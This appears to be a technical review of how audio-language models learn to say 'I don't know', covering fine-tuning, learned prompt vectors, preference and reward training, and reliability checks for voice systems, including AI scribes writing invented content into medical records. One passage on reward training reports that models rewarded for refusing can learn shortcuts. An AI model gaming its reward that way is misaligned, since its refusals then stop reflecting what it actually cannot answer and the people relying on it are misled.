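| Step-by-step | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Agent | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 22.3% | 9.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 22.2% | 8.3% |

The RGIs are as published, and the last two columns are recomputed as before. The methods are much closer to each other than their RGIs suggest. The agent did help on speech, where it declined 18% of the questions previously answered wrong and 9% of those previously answered right. Having its own transcript in the prompt may let the model notice when the words don't contain an answer, but the model may also just answer better from text.

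Other work gives little reason to expect reasoning to help in general. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni questions that assume an absent sound is present, such as how far away the seagulls are when the clip has none. When the absent sound was unrelated to the scene, the model accepted the false assumption 68.7% of the time, and 82.9% when told to think step by step. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that training text models for reasoning worsened their abstention by 24% on average. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

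### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

To build fine-tuning data, Ma and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio answer each question five times. If all five answers were right, they kept the correct answer as the training target. Otherwise they replaced it with "I don't know". They then trained the model for one pass over this data with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

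Because the labels come from the correct answers, they also identify mistakes the model makes every time, which repeated sampling alone would not reveal. But the five-out-of-five rule is strict. A question the model gets right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing. The rule relabelled 63.5% of the questions, although the model got only 44.4% wrong in the baseline run.

Some of that surplus probably comes from how the answers were marked. The model was wrong on all five attempts for 50.2% of the questions, so it was right at least once on the other 49.8%. That figure should not be lower than its accuracy on a single attempt, which was 55.6% when GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies. A simpler rule-based program put single-attempt accuracy at 49.2%, so the researchers may have used that program to mark the five attempts. If so, they trained the model to say "I don't know" to some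 questions that it had answered correctly in an unexpected format.

*REIN* (2026) uses a looser rule, counting a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one sampled answer is right. With four options and five samples, a model guessing at random would pass on 76% of questions. Even five right answers don't prove that a model used the audio. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Maheshwari and Raina, 2026), a small music model got 55.7% of the questions right with the music and 50.7% with silence in its place. Running each question once more with silent audio before training would identify those the model can answer without the recording.

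### Whether declining is a transferable "meta ability"

The researchers trained and tested on the same 1,000 questions, so a model's results on the kind of audio it was trained on are not a valid test. They therefore trained three versions, one each on sound, music and speech, and scored each on the other two kinds. The RGI was positive in all six cases, and they conclude that saying "I don't know" is a "meta ability" that carries over between kinds of audio.

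| Trained on | Tested on | Published RGI | Formerly wrong, declined | Formerly right, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Music | 0.19 | 56 of 150 (37%) | 32 of 184 (17%) |
| Sound | Speech | 0.23 | 35 of 164 (21%) | 14 of 169 (8%) |
| Music | Sound | 0.36 | 21 of 130 (16%) | 5 of 203 (2%) |
| Music | Speech | 0.15 | 28 of 164 (17%) | 16 of 169 (9%) |
| Speech | Sound | 0.35 | 32 of 130 (25%) | 9 of 203 (4%) |
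| Speech | Music | 0.27 | 25 of 150 (17%) | 16 of 184 (9%) |

Recomputing the refusals doesn't change the basic finding. In every row, the model declined questions it had previously answered wrong at least about twice as often as those it had answered right. It did so under the ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention declining. This is an advantage over the prompting methods, because users of a voice assistant won't add a sentence about declining themselves, though a developer can put one in the system prompt.

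It is less clear what transferred. The untrained model could already decline selectively on sound and music when the prompt allowed it, so training may have taught it mainly that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. Averaged over the six tests, the trained models caught about as many errors as the prompted model and refused slightly fewer right answers (8.3% versus 10.1%). On speech, however, the prompted model's refusals were close to random, and training on sound made them clearly selective.

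Much of the training also failed to carry over to other types of audio. The version trained on speech declined 56.8% of the speech questions but only about 12% of the sound and music questions. Some of the 56.8% must be due to memorisation, so the drop exaggerates how poorly the training carried over. Still, if the model had learned a general form of the five-out-of-five rule, it should have declined roughly 60% of the questions for every type of audio.

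Some of the transfer may come from the questions themselves. All three sets come from one benchmark and share a format, so a model could learn to answer "I don't know" to certain kinds of question, such as counting. That would work for any audio and would require no awareness of how well the model heard it. None of the tests added noise, so they don't show whether the trained model declines more often when a recording becomes harder to hear.

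A useful control would be to relabel the same share of questions as "I don't know" at random, train a model on those labels, and test it on another kind of audio. If its refusals were equally selective, the five-out-of-five labels would have taught the original model only a willingness to decline.

Ma and colleagues also varied LoRA's alpha setting, which controls how strongly the trained matrices affect the model. Stronger settings made the model decline more and lowered its RGI, eventually below 0. Very weak settings could give a high RGI with few refusals, because the index depends on a ratio. For example, a model that declined only four of 1,000 questions would get an excellent RGI if it would have answered three of those four wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes a Refusal Index for text models, which measures how well refusals track errors and is meant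 to stay stable as the refusal rate changes. Reporting the four counts, as in the first table above, would be simpler and would let readers compute whichever index they prefer.

### AnchorPrompt

In *AnchorPrompt* (October 2026), Mousavi and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train eight vectors, which they insert between the encoded recording and the question. These vectors have the same form as the vectors for words but needn't correspond to any actual words. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the eight vectors contain 28,672 numbers in total, and training them on 1,200 questions took 3.3 hours on one graphics card.

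The researchers first save the model's answer to each question with the clean recording. They then add noise, silence random pieces of the recording, or insert a false claim about the answer, and train the eight vectors so that the model still gives its saved answer. When the whole recording is silent or white noise is at −20 dB, the target is "CANNOT DETERMINE" instead. They do not use the correct answers to set any of these targets.

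The researchers compared the learned vectors with a hand-written instruction to answer when the audible evidence supports an option and decline otherwise. The table gives the results on MMAU.

| Model and prompt | Answered despite silence | Answered despite noise at −20 dB | Declined with clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, original | 73.3% | 59.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, instruction | 47.8% | 38.9% | 15.5% |
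| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AnchorPrompt | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, original | 39.1% | 27.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, instruction | 40.2% | 28.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, AnchorPrompt | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, instruction | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, AnchorPrompt | 6.7% | 13.4% | 0.0% |

Across all three benchmarks, the models with AnchorPrompt answered at most 6.7% of questions when the audio was silent and 13.4% at −20 dB, and they declined at most 0.3% when it was clean. The instruction, by contrast, made Qwen2.5-Omni decline as many as 33.4% of questions with clean audio on MMAR, the hardest benchmark. No wording in the study had got Audio Flamingo 3 to decline, but eight extra input vectors did, so the frozen model must already have been able to tell silence and loud hiss from a normal recording.

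However, the models were trained on exactly these two conditions. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the results show the models following their trained refusal targets, not a general ability to detect missing evidence. A volume meter and a detector for steady hiss could do much the same job. The researchers also tested two new conditions, reverberation and a different order of options, but the correct response in both is still to answer.

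The training may also teach the model to guess when a recording is partly damaged. When noise is at −10 dB or 80% of the recording is silent, the training target is still the answer to the clean recording, whether or not the part that contains it is audible. If the missing part holds the only mention of a city, the model learns to pick a city anyway. The *Pardon?* test creates this situation by masking one word to remove the answer, so running it with AnchorPrompt would show whether the training encourages guessing.

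Fewer refusals on clean audio also meant more wrong answers, which the headline figures don't show. On SAKURA, the original Qwen2.5-Omni answered 65.9% of clean questions correctly, declined 16.2% and got 17.9% wrong. With AnchorPrompt, it answered 75.1% correctly, declined none and got 24.9% wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 57% of the questions it used to decline, compared with 79% of those it had always answered. The original refusals were therefore somewhat informative, and training removed them. For a music player, the extra correct answers are worth the extra errors, but the original model might be better for an application in which errors have serious consequences.

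### Preference training with degraded audio

Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Seth and colleagues used 120,000 such pairs to train Qwen2.5-Omni to reject false assumptions about sounds. When a question assumed that a plausible but absent sound was present, the share of replies that accepted the assumption fell from 79.2% to 40.2%. But when the question asked directly whether such a sound was present, the share of false confirmations rose from 28.3% to 33.2%. The researchers included questions about real sounds so that the model wouldn't learn to deny everything, and they conclude that it didn't, but they don't report how often it denied real sounds.

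Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, used damaged recordings instead. Part of their training compares the same correct answer y with an intact recording a and a distorted one ã:

Loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y|a) / π₀(y|a)] − β · log[π(y|ã) / π₀(y|ã)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, σ the logistic function, and β a constant set to 0.2. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the model's answer depends more on the audio. For example, it falls to 0.56 if the answer becomes twice as likely with the intact recording and half as likely with the distorted one.

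Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 70.0% on a test about sound scenes, and from 55.6% to 83.0% on yes-or-no questions about which sounds occur. Most of the gain probably comes from ordinary training on similar questions. In a validation run that used silence as the distortion, accuracy was 71.4% with the term above and still 68.9% without it.

The method never teaches the model to decline. Its prompts call for a letter or a single "yes" or "no", so probability taken from the correct answer mostly goes to a wrong one. The distortions also don't reliably show when a model should be unsure. A dog's bark played backwards is still recognisable, and the noise setting that worked best overall was about 2% of the recording's amplitude, or roughly 34 dB below it, which hardly anyone would notice. It would be easy to add pairs in which "I can't hear that" is preferred to any answer about a silent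 recording.

Three related studies also encourage models to rely on the recording but don't train them to abstain. *OmniDPO* (2025) lowers the probability of an answer when the audio is muted, and *AHA* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-Omni to prefer accurate descriptions over plausible inventions. *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear* (2025) adds training examples about absent sounds, which made a model much better at answering "no" when asked about them, though a correct "no" is still an answer rather than an abstention.

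To reduce the over-refusal that remains after "I don't know" fine-tuning, *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies preference training directly to vision-language models' choice between answering and declining. Combining the two kinds of training would be a natural next step for Ma and colleagues' method.

### Rewards for declining

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own responses and learns to favor those that earn a high reward. Nobody seems to have used it to teach an audio-language model to abstain. *Audio-Thinker* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards accuracy and the quality of the reasoning. *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment* (2025) describes several similar projects, and its own method rewards the same correct response to different spoken versions of a request.

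Rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes this point about text models, noting that if wrong answers and refusals both earn nothing, answering never scores lower than declining. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, while a right answer earns 1 and a refusal 0, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A developer could set the penalty according to how much harm a wrong answer does.

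Developers of audio-language models could copy methods used for text models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter text model, first on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and then with reinforcement learning. The model is trained to decline unanswerable questions and then ask for clarification or name the missing information. A voice assistant that missed the name of a city needs to do the same, but Ma and colleagues' model can only say that it doesn't know. They list asking for more information as future work.

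These methods may not be dependable yet. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) cites work showing that models rewarded for refusing can learn shortcuts. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a separate component trained to decide which answers of the text model Qwen3-14B to keep. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains. On a set of trivia questions, the separate component let the system answer 30.9%, with 14.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 20.2% answered and 23.0% of those wrong when using a cutoff on the model's calibrated confidence. Terven and colleagues consider reliable abstention across datasets unsolved, which is a reason to doubt that a "meta ability" found within one audio benchmark extends much further. Their result also favours leaving the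 model unchanged and using an outside predictor to decide when to decline, like the one Javadi and colleagues trained on the audio encoder.

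## Adding a reliability check to a voice system in use

A reliability check is most useful when a voice system acts on speech or writes it into a record. Mistakes are harder to catch in these cases because the speaker may never see how the system interpreted the speech, whereas a user who gets an answer to the wrong question often notices and asks again. Adding a check requires deciding where to put it, how sensitive to make it and what happens when it raises an alarm.

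### Documented and anticipated harm

AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, have already made documented errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes errors collected by Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found invented drug use in a medical letter.

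These cases involve false records and false information given to patients, not physical injury. They are also weak evidence of how often such errors occur, since Healthwatch heard mainly from people who had noticed something wrong. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) explains that the research began because patients had reported such errors. In Canada, according to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026), Ontario's auditor general found that AI scribes had produced made-up referrals and wrong drug names, and warned that this could lead to harmful treatment.

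The best evidence on how often scribes make errors comes from test consultations. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 of them through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and two other model runs tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians, one of them a co-author, checked separate samples and upheld 32 of 33 errors. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented, 24.8% of the notes had a surviving error.

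Many of these errors were not speech recognition errors. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. One of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio, so its errors couldn't have come from processing sound. A check on the recording might catch a garbled drug name, but it would miss a made-up examination in the notes if the recording was clear.

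One lost or changed word, as with "null", could cause harm in other settings too. To take some hypothetical examples, an ambulance could go to the wrong house if the transcript of an emergency call turned "fifteen" into "fifty", a car could navigate to the wrong street, and the minutes of a meeting could record a decision that the group rejected.

Human review is the usual safeguard. NHS England tells staff to check AI scribes' notes before adding them to a patient's record. But a busy clinician can easily miss an error in a fluent note, and Stanciuc reports that patients are often the ones who notice. Fortune (2025) describes an English medical practice that apparently let an AI tool's factual errors into a patient's record even though review was required, though that tool may not have worked from audio.

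### Where to put the check

A check can run before the model generates a reply, after it, or outside the model. The encoder-based predictor, which runs before the reply, put about four in five recordings in the right reliability class. It adds almost no computation because the audio encoder has to run anyway. For a recording of about 12 seconds, Javadi and colleagues measured 1.89 trillion operations for Qwen2-Audio's encoder, 2.12 million for the predictor, and 4.21 trillion for the language model to read its input. If the predictor stops a request, the system avoids the language model's reading step, which is 69% of the computation before the reply, as well as the computation needed to write the reply.

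Sampling ten answers takes far more computation. Twelve seconds of audio become about 300 vectors, and the language model performs roughly 14 billion operations on each, or about 4.2 trillion in total. At the same rate per token, ten 40-token replies would take another 5.6 trillion.

| Check | Extra operations | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-based predictor | 2.12 million | The encoder's vectors |
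| First-token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Ten sampled replies, reusing the processed input | About 5.6 trillion | The replies |
| Ten sampled replies, processing the input each time | About 48 trillion | The replies |

A server can generate the samples in parallel, so the user wouldn't wait ten times as long, but the operator would still pay for the computation. First-token probability suits live conversation because it is available before the rest of the answer. However, it works better for multiple-choice questions than for free-form replies.

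The early check predicts only transcription errors, so detecting unsupported answers and unfaithful notes requires a check on the output. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. A checker that goes through a note statement by statement could still miss something left out, such as the consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription that one of the English scribes omitted.

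Customers of a hosted model usually can't access its encoder, so they have to run their check outside the model. They could run a separate speech recogniser on the same audio and compare its version of the request with the model's, though the two may agree and both be wrong. They could also ask the user to confirm the request.

Newer products also make a reliability check harder to time. Javadi and colleagues tested complete utterances, but GPT-Live-1 listens and speaks at the same time, so there may be no clear point where the recording ends and the reply begins. A more natural place for the check is the handover to other models and tools. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 can delegate actions, and the developer's application can stop an action at that point even if the voice model has already started talking.

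The check should receive the same audio as the model. If a denoiser processes the audio before the model does, the check has to come after the denoiser, because denoising can add errors.

### Setting the threshold

Grace and Wang suggest using Bayesian decision theory to choose between keeping an answer, revising it and abstaining. In the simplest version, the system either acts or asks the user to repeat. Suppose a wrong action is 10 times as bad as asking for a repeat. If the chance of failure is p, acting is on average 10p times as bad as asking, so the system should ask when p is above 10%. For a music player, a wrong action might be only twice as bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. For a medication record, the threshold could be well below 1%.

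This assumes that the repeat always works. If it fails with probability q and the system then acts on it anyway, asking costs 1 + 10q, and the rule becomes

ask if p > 0.1 + q

If the repeat has a 5% chance of failing, the threshold rises to 15%. If the repeat is as likely to fail as the first attempt, asking for it is never worth it.

In an invented example, a voice system would get 80 of 1,000 requests wrong. A check catches 60 of those errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other 920 requests, which is 46, so the system asks users to repeat 106 requests. The table assigns a penalty of 3 units to handing a request to a person.

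| Policy | Wrong actions | Repeats | Passed to a person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Ask again, and every repeat succeeds | 20 | 106 | 0 | 306 |
| Ask again in the same noise, then act | 80 | 106 | 0 | 906 |
| Ask again in the same noise, check again, then pass to a person | 35 | 106 | 47 | 597 |

The last two rows assume the worst case, in which all 60 requests fail again when users repeat them. In that case, asking once and acting on the second attempt is worse than having no check, because users repeat themselves without getting a better result. It becomes better than no check once about 18% of the failed requests succeed on the second attempt. In the last row, the check also runs on the repeats, with the same error rates, and catches 45 of the 60 failures.

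The false-alarm rate in the example is deliberately high. In the tests by Javadi and colleagues, the predictors wrongly flagged only 0.5% to 1.4% of the recordings that the three models could transcribe perfectly. A live system will also have to handle the doubtful cases that those tests left out.

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If only 5 of 1,000 requests would fail and the check still flagged 5% of the others, the total loss would be 66 units with the check and 50 without it.

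### Turning a score into a probability

The 10% rule requires a real probability, and a classifier's output may not be one. If the four reliability classes are equally common in the predictor's training data, 75% of the examples contain at least one transcription error, whereas only 8% of live requests fail in the invented example above.

A team can correct for this by converting the prediction to odds, multiplying by the live odds of failure and dividing by the training odds of failure. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1. The live odds are 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, and the training odds are 0.75/0.25, or 3. The corrected odds are therefore 0.029, which means the real chance of failure is about 3%. If the system is meant to act when the real chance of failure reaches 10%, it should act only when the raw prediction reaches 79%. Without the correction, it would interrupt users far too often.

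The correction assumes that live failures resemble the failures in training, which they may not. Fitting the relationship between score and failure on a few thousand real requests is safer, if the team can get them transcribed.

The team also has to decide what counts as a failure. In the predictor's "minor degradation" class, up to 10% of the words are wrong. That is harmless in most requests to play a song, but the one wrong word in a sentence of 20 could be "null" or the name of a drug, so a medical system should treat the minor class as a failure. The predictors often confuse minor with moderate degradation, but this matters little if both lead to the same action.

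### What to do after an alarm

Asking the user to repeat the request makes sense when the audio was poor but may improve. A narrower question, such as which city the user meant, is often better because a shorter answer leaves less for the system to misrecognize. Passing the request to a person is better when the noise won't stop or the user has already repeated the request. In an emergency, it may be right to do this immediately.

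Switching to slower reasoning addresses a different problem. *Walking Through Uncertainty* tested a system that answers directly when its uncertainty is at most 0.25, and otherwise describes the audio and reasons step by step before answering. The table gives accuracies and this mixed system's token use as a share of the tokens used by full reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Always direct | Always reasoning | Reasoning only when uncertain | Tokens used |
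|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMAU | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, SAKURA | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMAR | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 61% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 24% |

Switching helped on benchmarks where reasoning helped. It didn't help on MMAR, even though that benchmark is meant to require several steps of reasoning. A good uncertainty score can find the doubtful questions, but the benefit of switching still depends on how well the fallback answers them.

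If the score is discrete semantic entropy over ten samples, its smallest value above zero is 0.33, which occurs when nine samples agree and one differs. A cutoff of 0.25 would then trigger reasoning unless all ten agree, as would any other cutoff between 0 and 0.32. That would fit the researchers' remark that small changes to the threshold made little difference. Generating the ten samples also uses tokens, so the saving is smaller than reported if the reported percentages leave them out.

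None of these benchmarks tested audio with added noise. More reasoning can't recover a word drowned out by a passing lorry, and it gives the model more opportunity to substitute a plausible one.

Grace and Wang found that telling models how uncertain they were made their answers less accurate. They showed models the question, their previous answer and an uncertainty score, and asked them to revise the answer if necessary. Some prompts also explained what the score meant or gave 30 worked examples. Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by as much as 23.6 points when the models reasoned before revising.

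The request to revise may have caused most of the harm, since it might suggest to a model that the first answer was wrong. Repeating the experiment with random scores would test this. Either way, ordinary code rather than the model should compare the score with the threshold and choose the next step.

### What providers tell developers

OpenAI's prompting guide for its Realtime voice models, gpt-realtime-2 and gpt-realtime-1.5, covers unclear audio at length. Its sample instructions for gpt-realtime-2 tell the model to ask for clarification instead of guessing missing words, reasoning about them or calling tools. The model should not ask twice in the same words. If the audio contains only silence, hold music or a conversation with someone else, the model should call a tool that does nothing and keep listening. A sample rule transfers the caller to a person after three consecutive attempts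 without usable input.

These instructions take effect only if the model notices that the audio is unclear. Qwen2-Audio judged this poorly when researchers asked it directly. OpenAI's models may be much better, but the guide gives recorded examples, not error rates. According to the guide, changing "inaudible" to "unintelligible" in one instruction improved the handling of noise, which suggests that developers should test the exact wording they use.

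Confirmation avoids this weakness because the user does the checking. OpenAI advises developers to have the model read order numbers and similar identifiers back digit by digit before using them, and to confirm payments, cancellations and other changes. If the model recognizes each digit correctly 98% of the time, it gets all eight digits of an order number right only 85% of the time. That 15% chance of failure is above the 10% threshold, so the system should confirm every such number, whether or not the reliability check raises an alarm. OpenAI advises against confirmation for harmless lookups that don't depend on an exact number.

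GPT-Live has powered ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). For developers, OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* includes an optional instruction for the model to ask only about the unclear part of a name, date or number, such as whether the last letter was B or D. It recommends adding the instruction if testing shows a need. It also makes the developer's application responsible for checking that the user has confirmed an action. This is sensible because a program can enforce a confirmation that a voice model might skip.

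By contrast, a sample prompt in Google's *Live API best practices* tells an appointment-booking agent not to repeat back what the client says, to keep the conversation lively. A developer who copies it should add an exception for dates and times, or the agent could book a misheard one without confirming it. Phonic, another provider of voice agents, advises developers to script what the agent says when an answer is unintelligible and to set concrete conditions for a transfer, such as a caller mentioning chest pain.

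### Checks before release

A team should test the whole system, with its real microphones and audio processing, on requests from the people and places it will serve. Short commands and a range of accents need deliberate inclusion, since the published test of the encoder-based predictor largely leaves them out. The most useful measurements are:

- **Missed failures and false alarms**, separately for each setting and group of speakers. An overall average can hide a check that fails for one accent.
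- **How often a repeat succeeds in the same noise.** This supplies q in the threshold rule. People also speak differently when they repeat themselves, so playing the first recording again is no substitute.
- **The final action or record.** A correct transcript doesn't help if the system then books the wrong day.

The test needs enough failures to estimate the check's miss rate. Even if the check catches all 60 failures in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 5%. If the system fails on 8% of requests, finding 60 failures takes about 750 requests.

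For notes and summaries, the standard for judging errors has to stay fixed. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction to the AI reviewers with a lenient one, the share of proposed errors that the reviewers upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, even though the notes and the reviewing model were the same. A team that changed its standard between two releases could easily mistake the resulting change for an improvement in the system.

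The team should repeat the test whenever the model changes. It may be hard to tell when a hosted product has changed. The researchers had no version number for any of the three scribes in the study, for example. Running a fixed set of recordings every week would reveal many unannounced changes. For an open model, the encoder-based predictor needs retraining if the encoder changes, and it may need new labels even if only the language model changes.

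### Signs that a check is failing

After release, the alarm rate is the easiest thing to monitor. A sudden shift while users and their surroundings stay the same suggests that an update has altered the scores. A rate close to zero may mean that the check has stopped receiving audio.

Users' behaviour can help show whether the check is missing failures or raising false alarms. If people often say "No, I said Boston" after requests that raised no alarm, the check is missing failures. If users are asked to repeat themselves and the second transcript usually matches the first, many alarms were probably false, although the model could also have made the same mistake twice. If callers have to repeat themselves many times, or hang up after the first repeat, asking again isn't working.

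These signs depend on someone noticing the error, and a wrong entry in a record may go unnoticed. The team therefore needs people to listen, with users' permission, to a random sample of the requests that raised no alarm. In the invented example, 20 of the 894 such requests were wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain four or five errors on average.

Corrections by human reviewers are harder to interpret. If clinicians edit fewer notes each month, the notes may be getting better or the clinicians may have stopped reading them closely. A second person could compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings to find out which.
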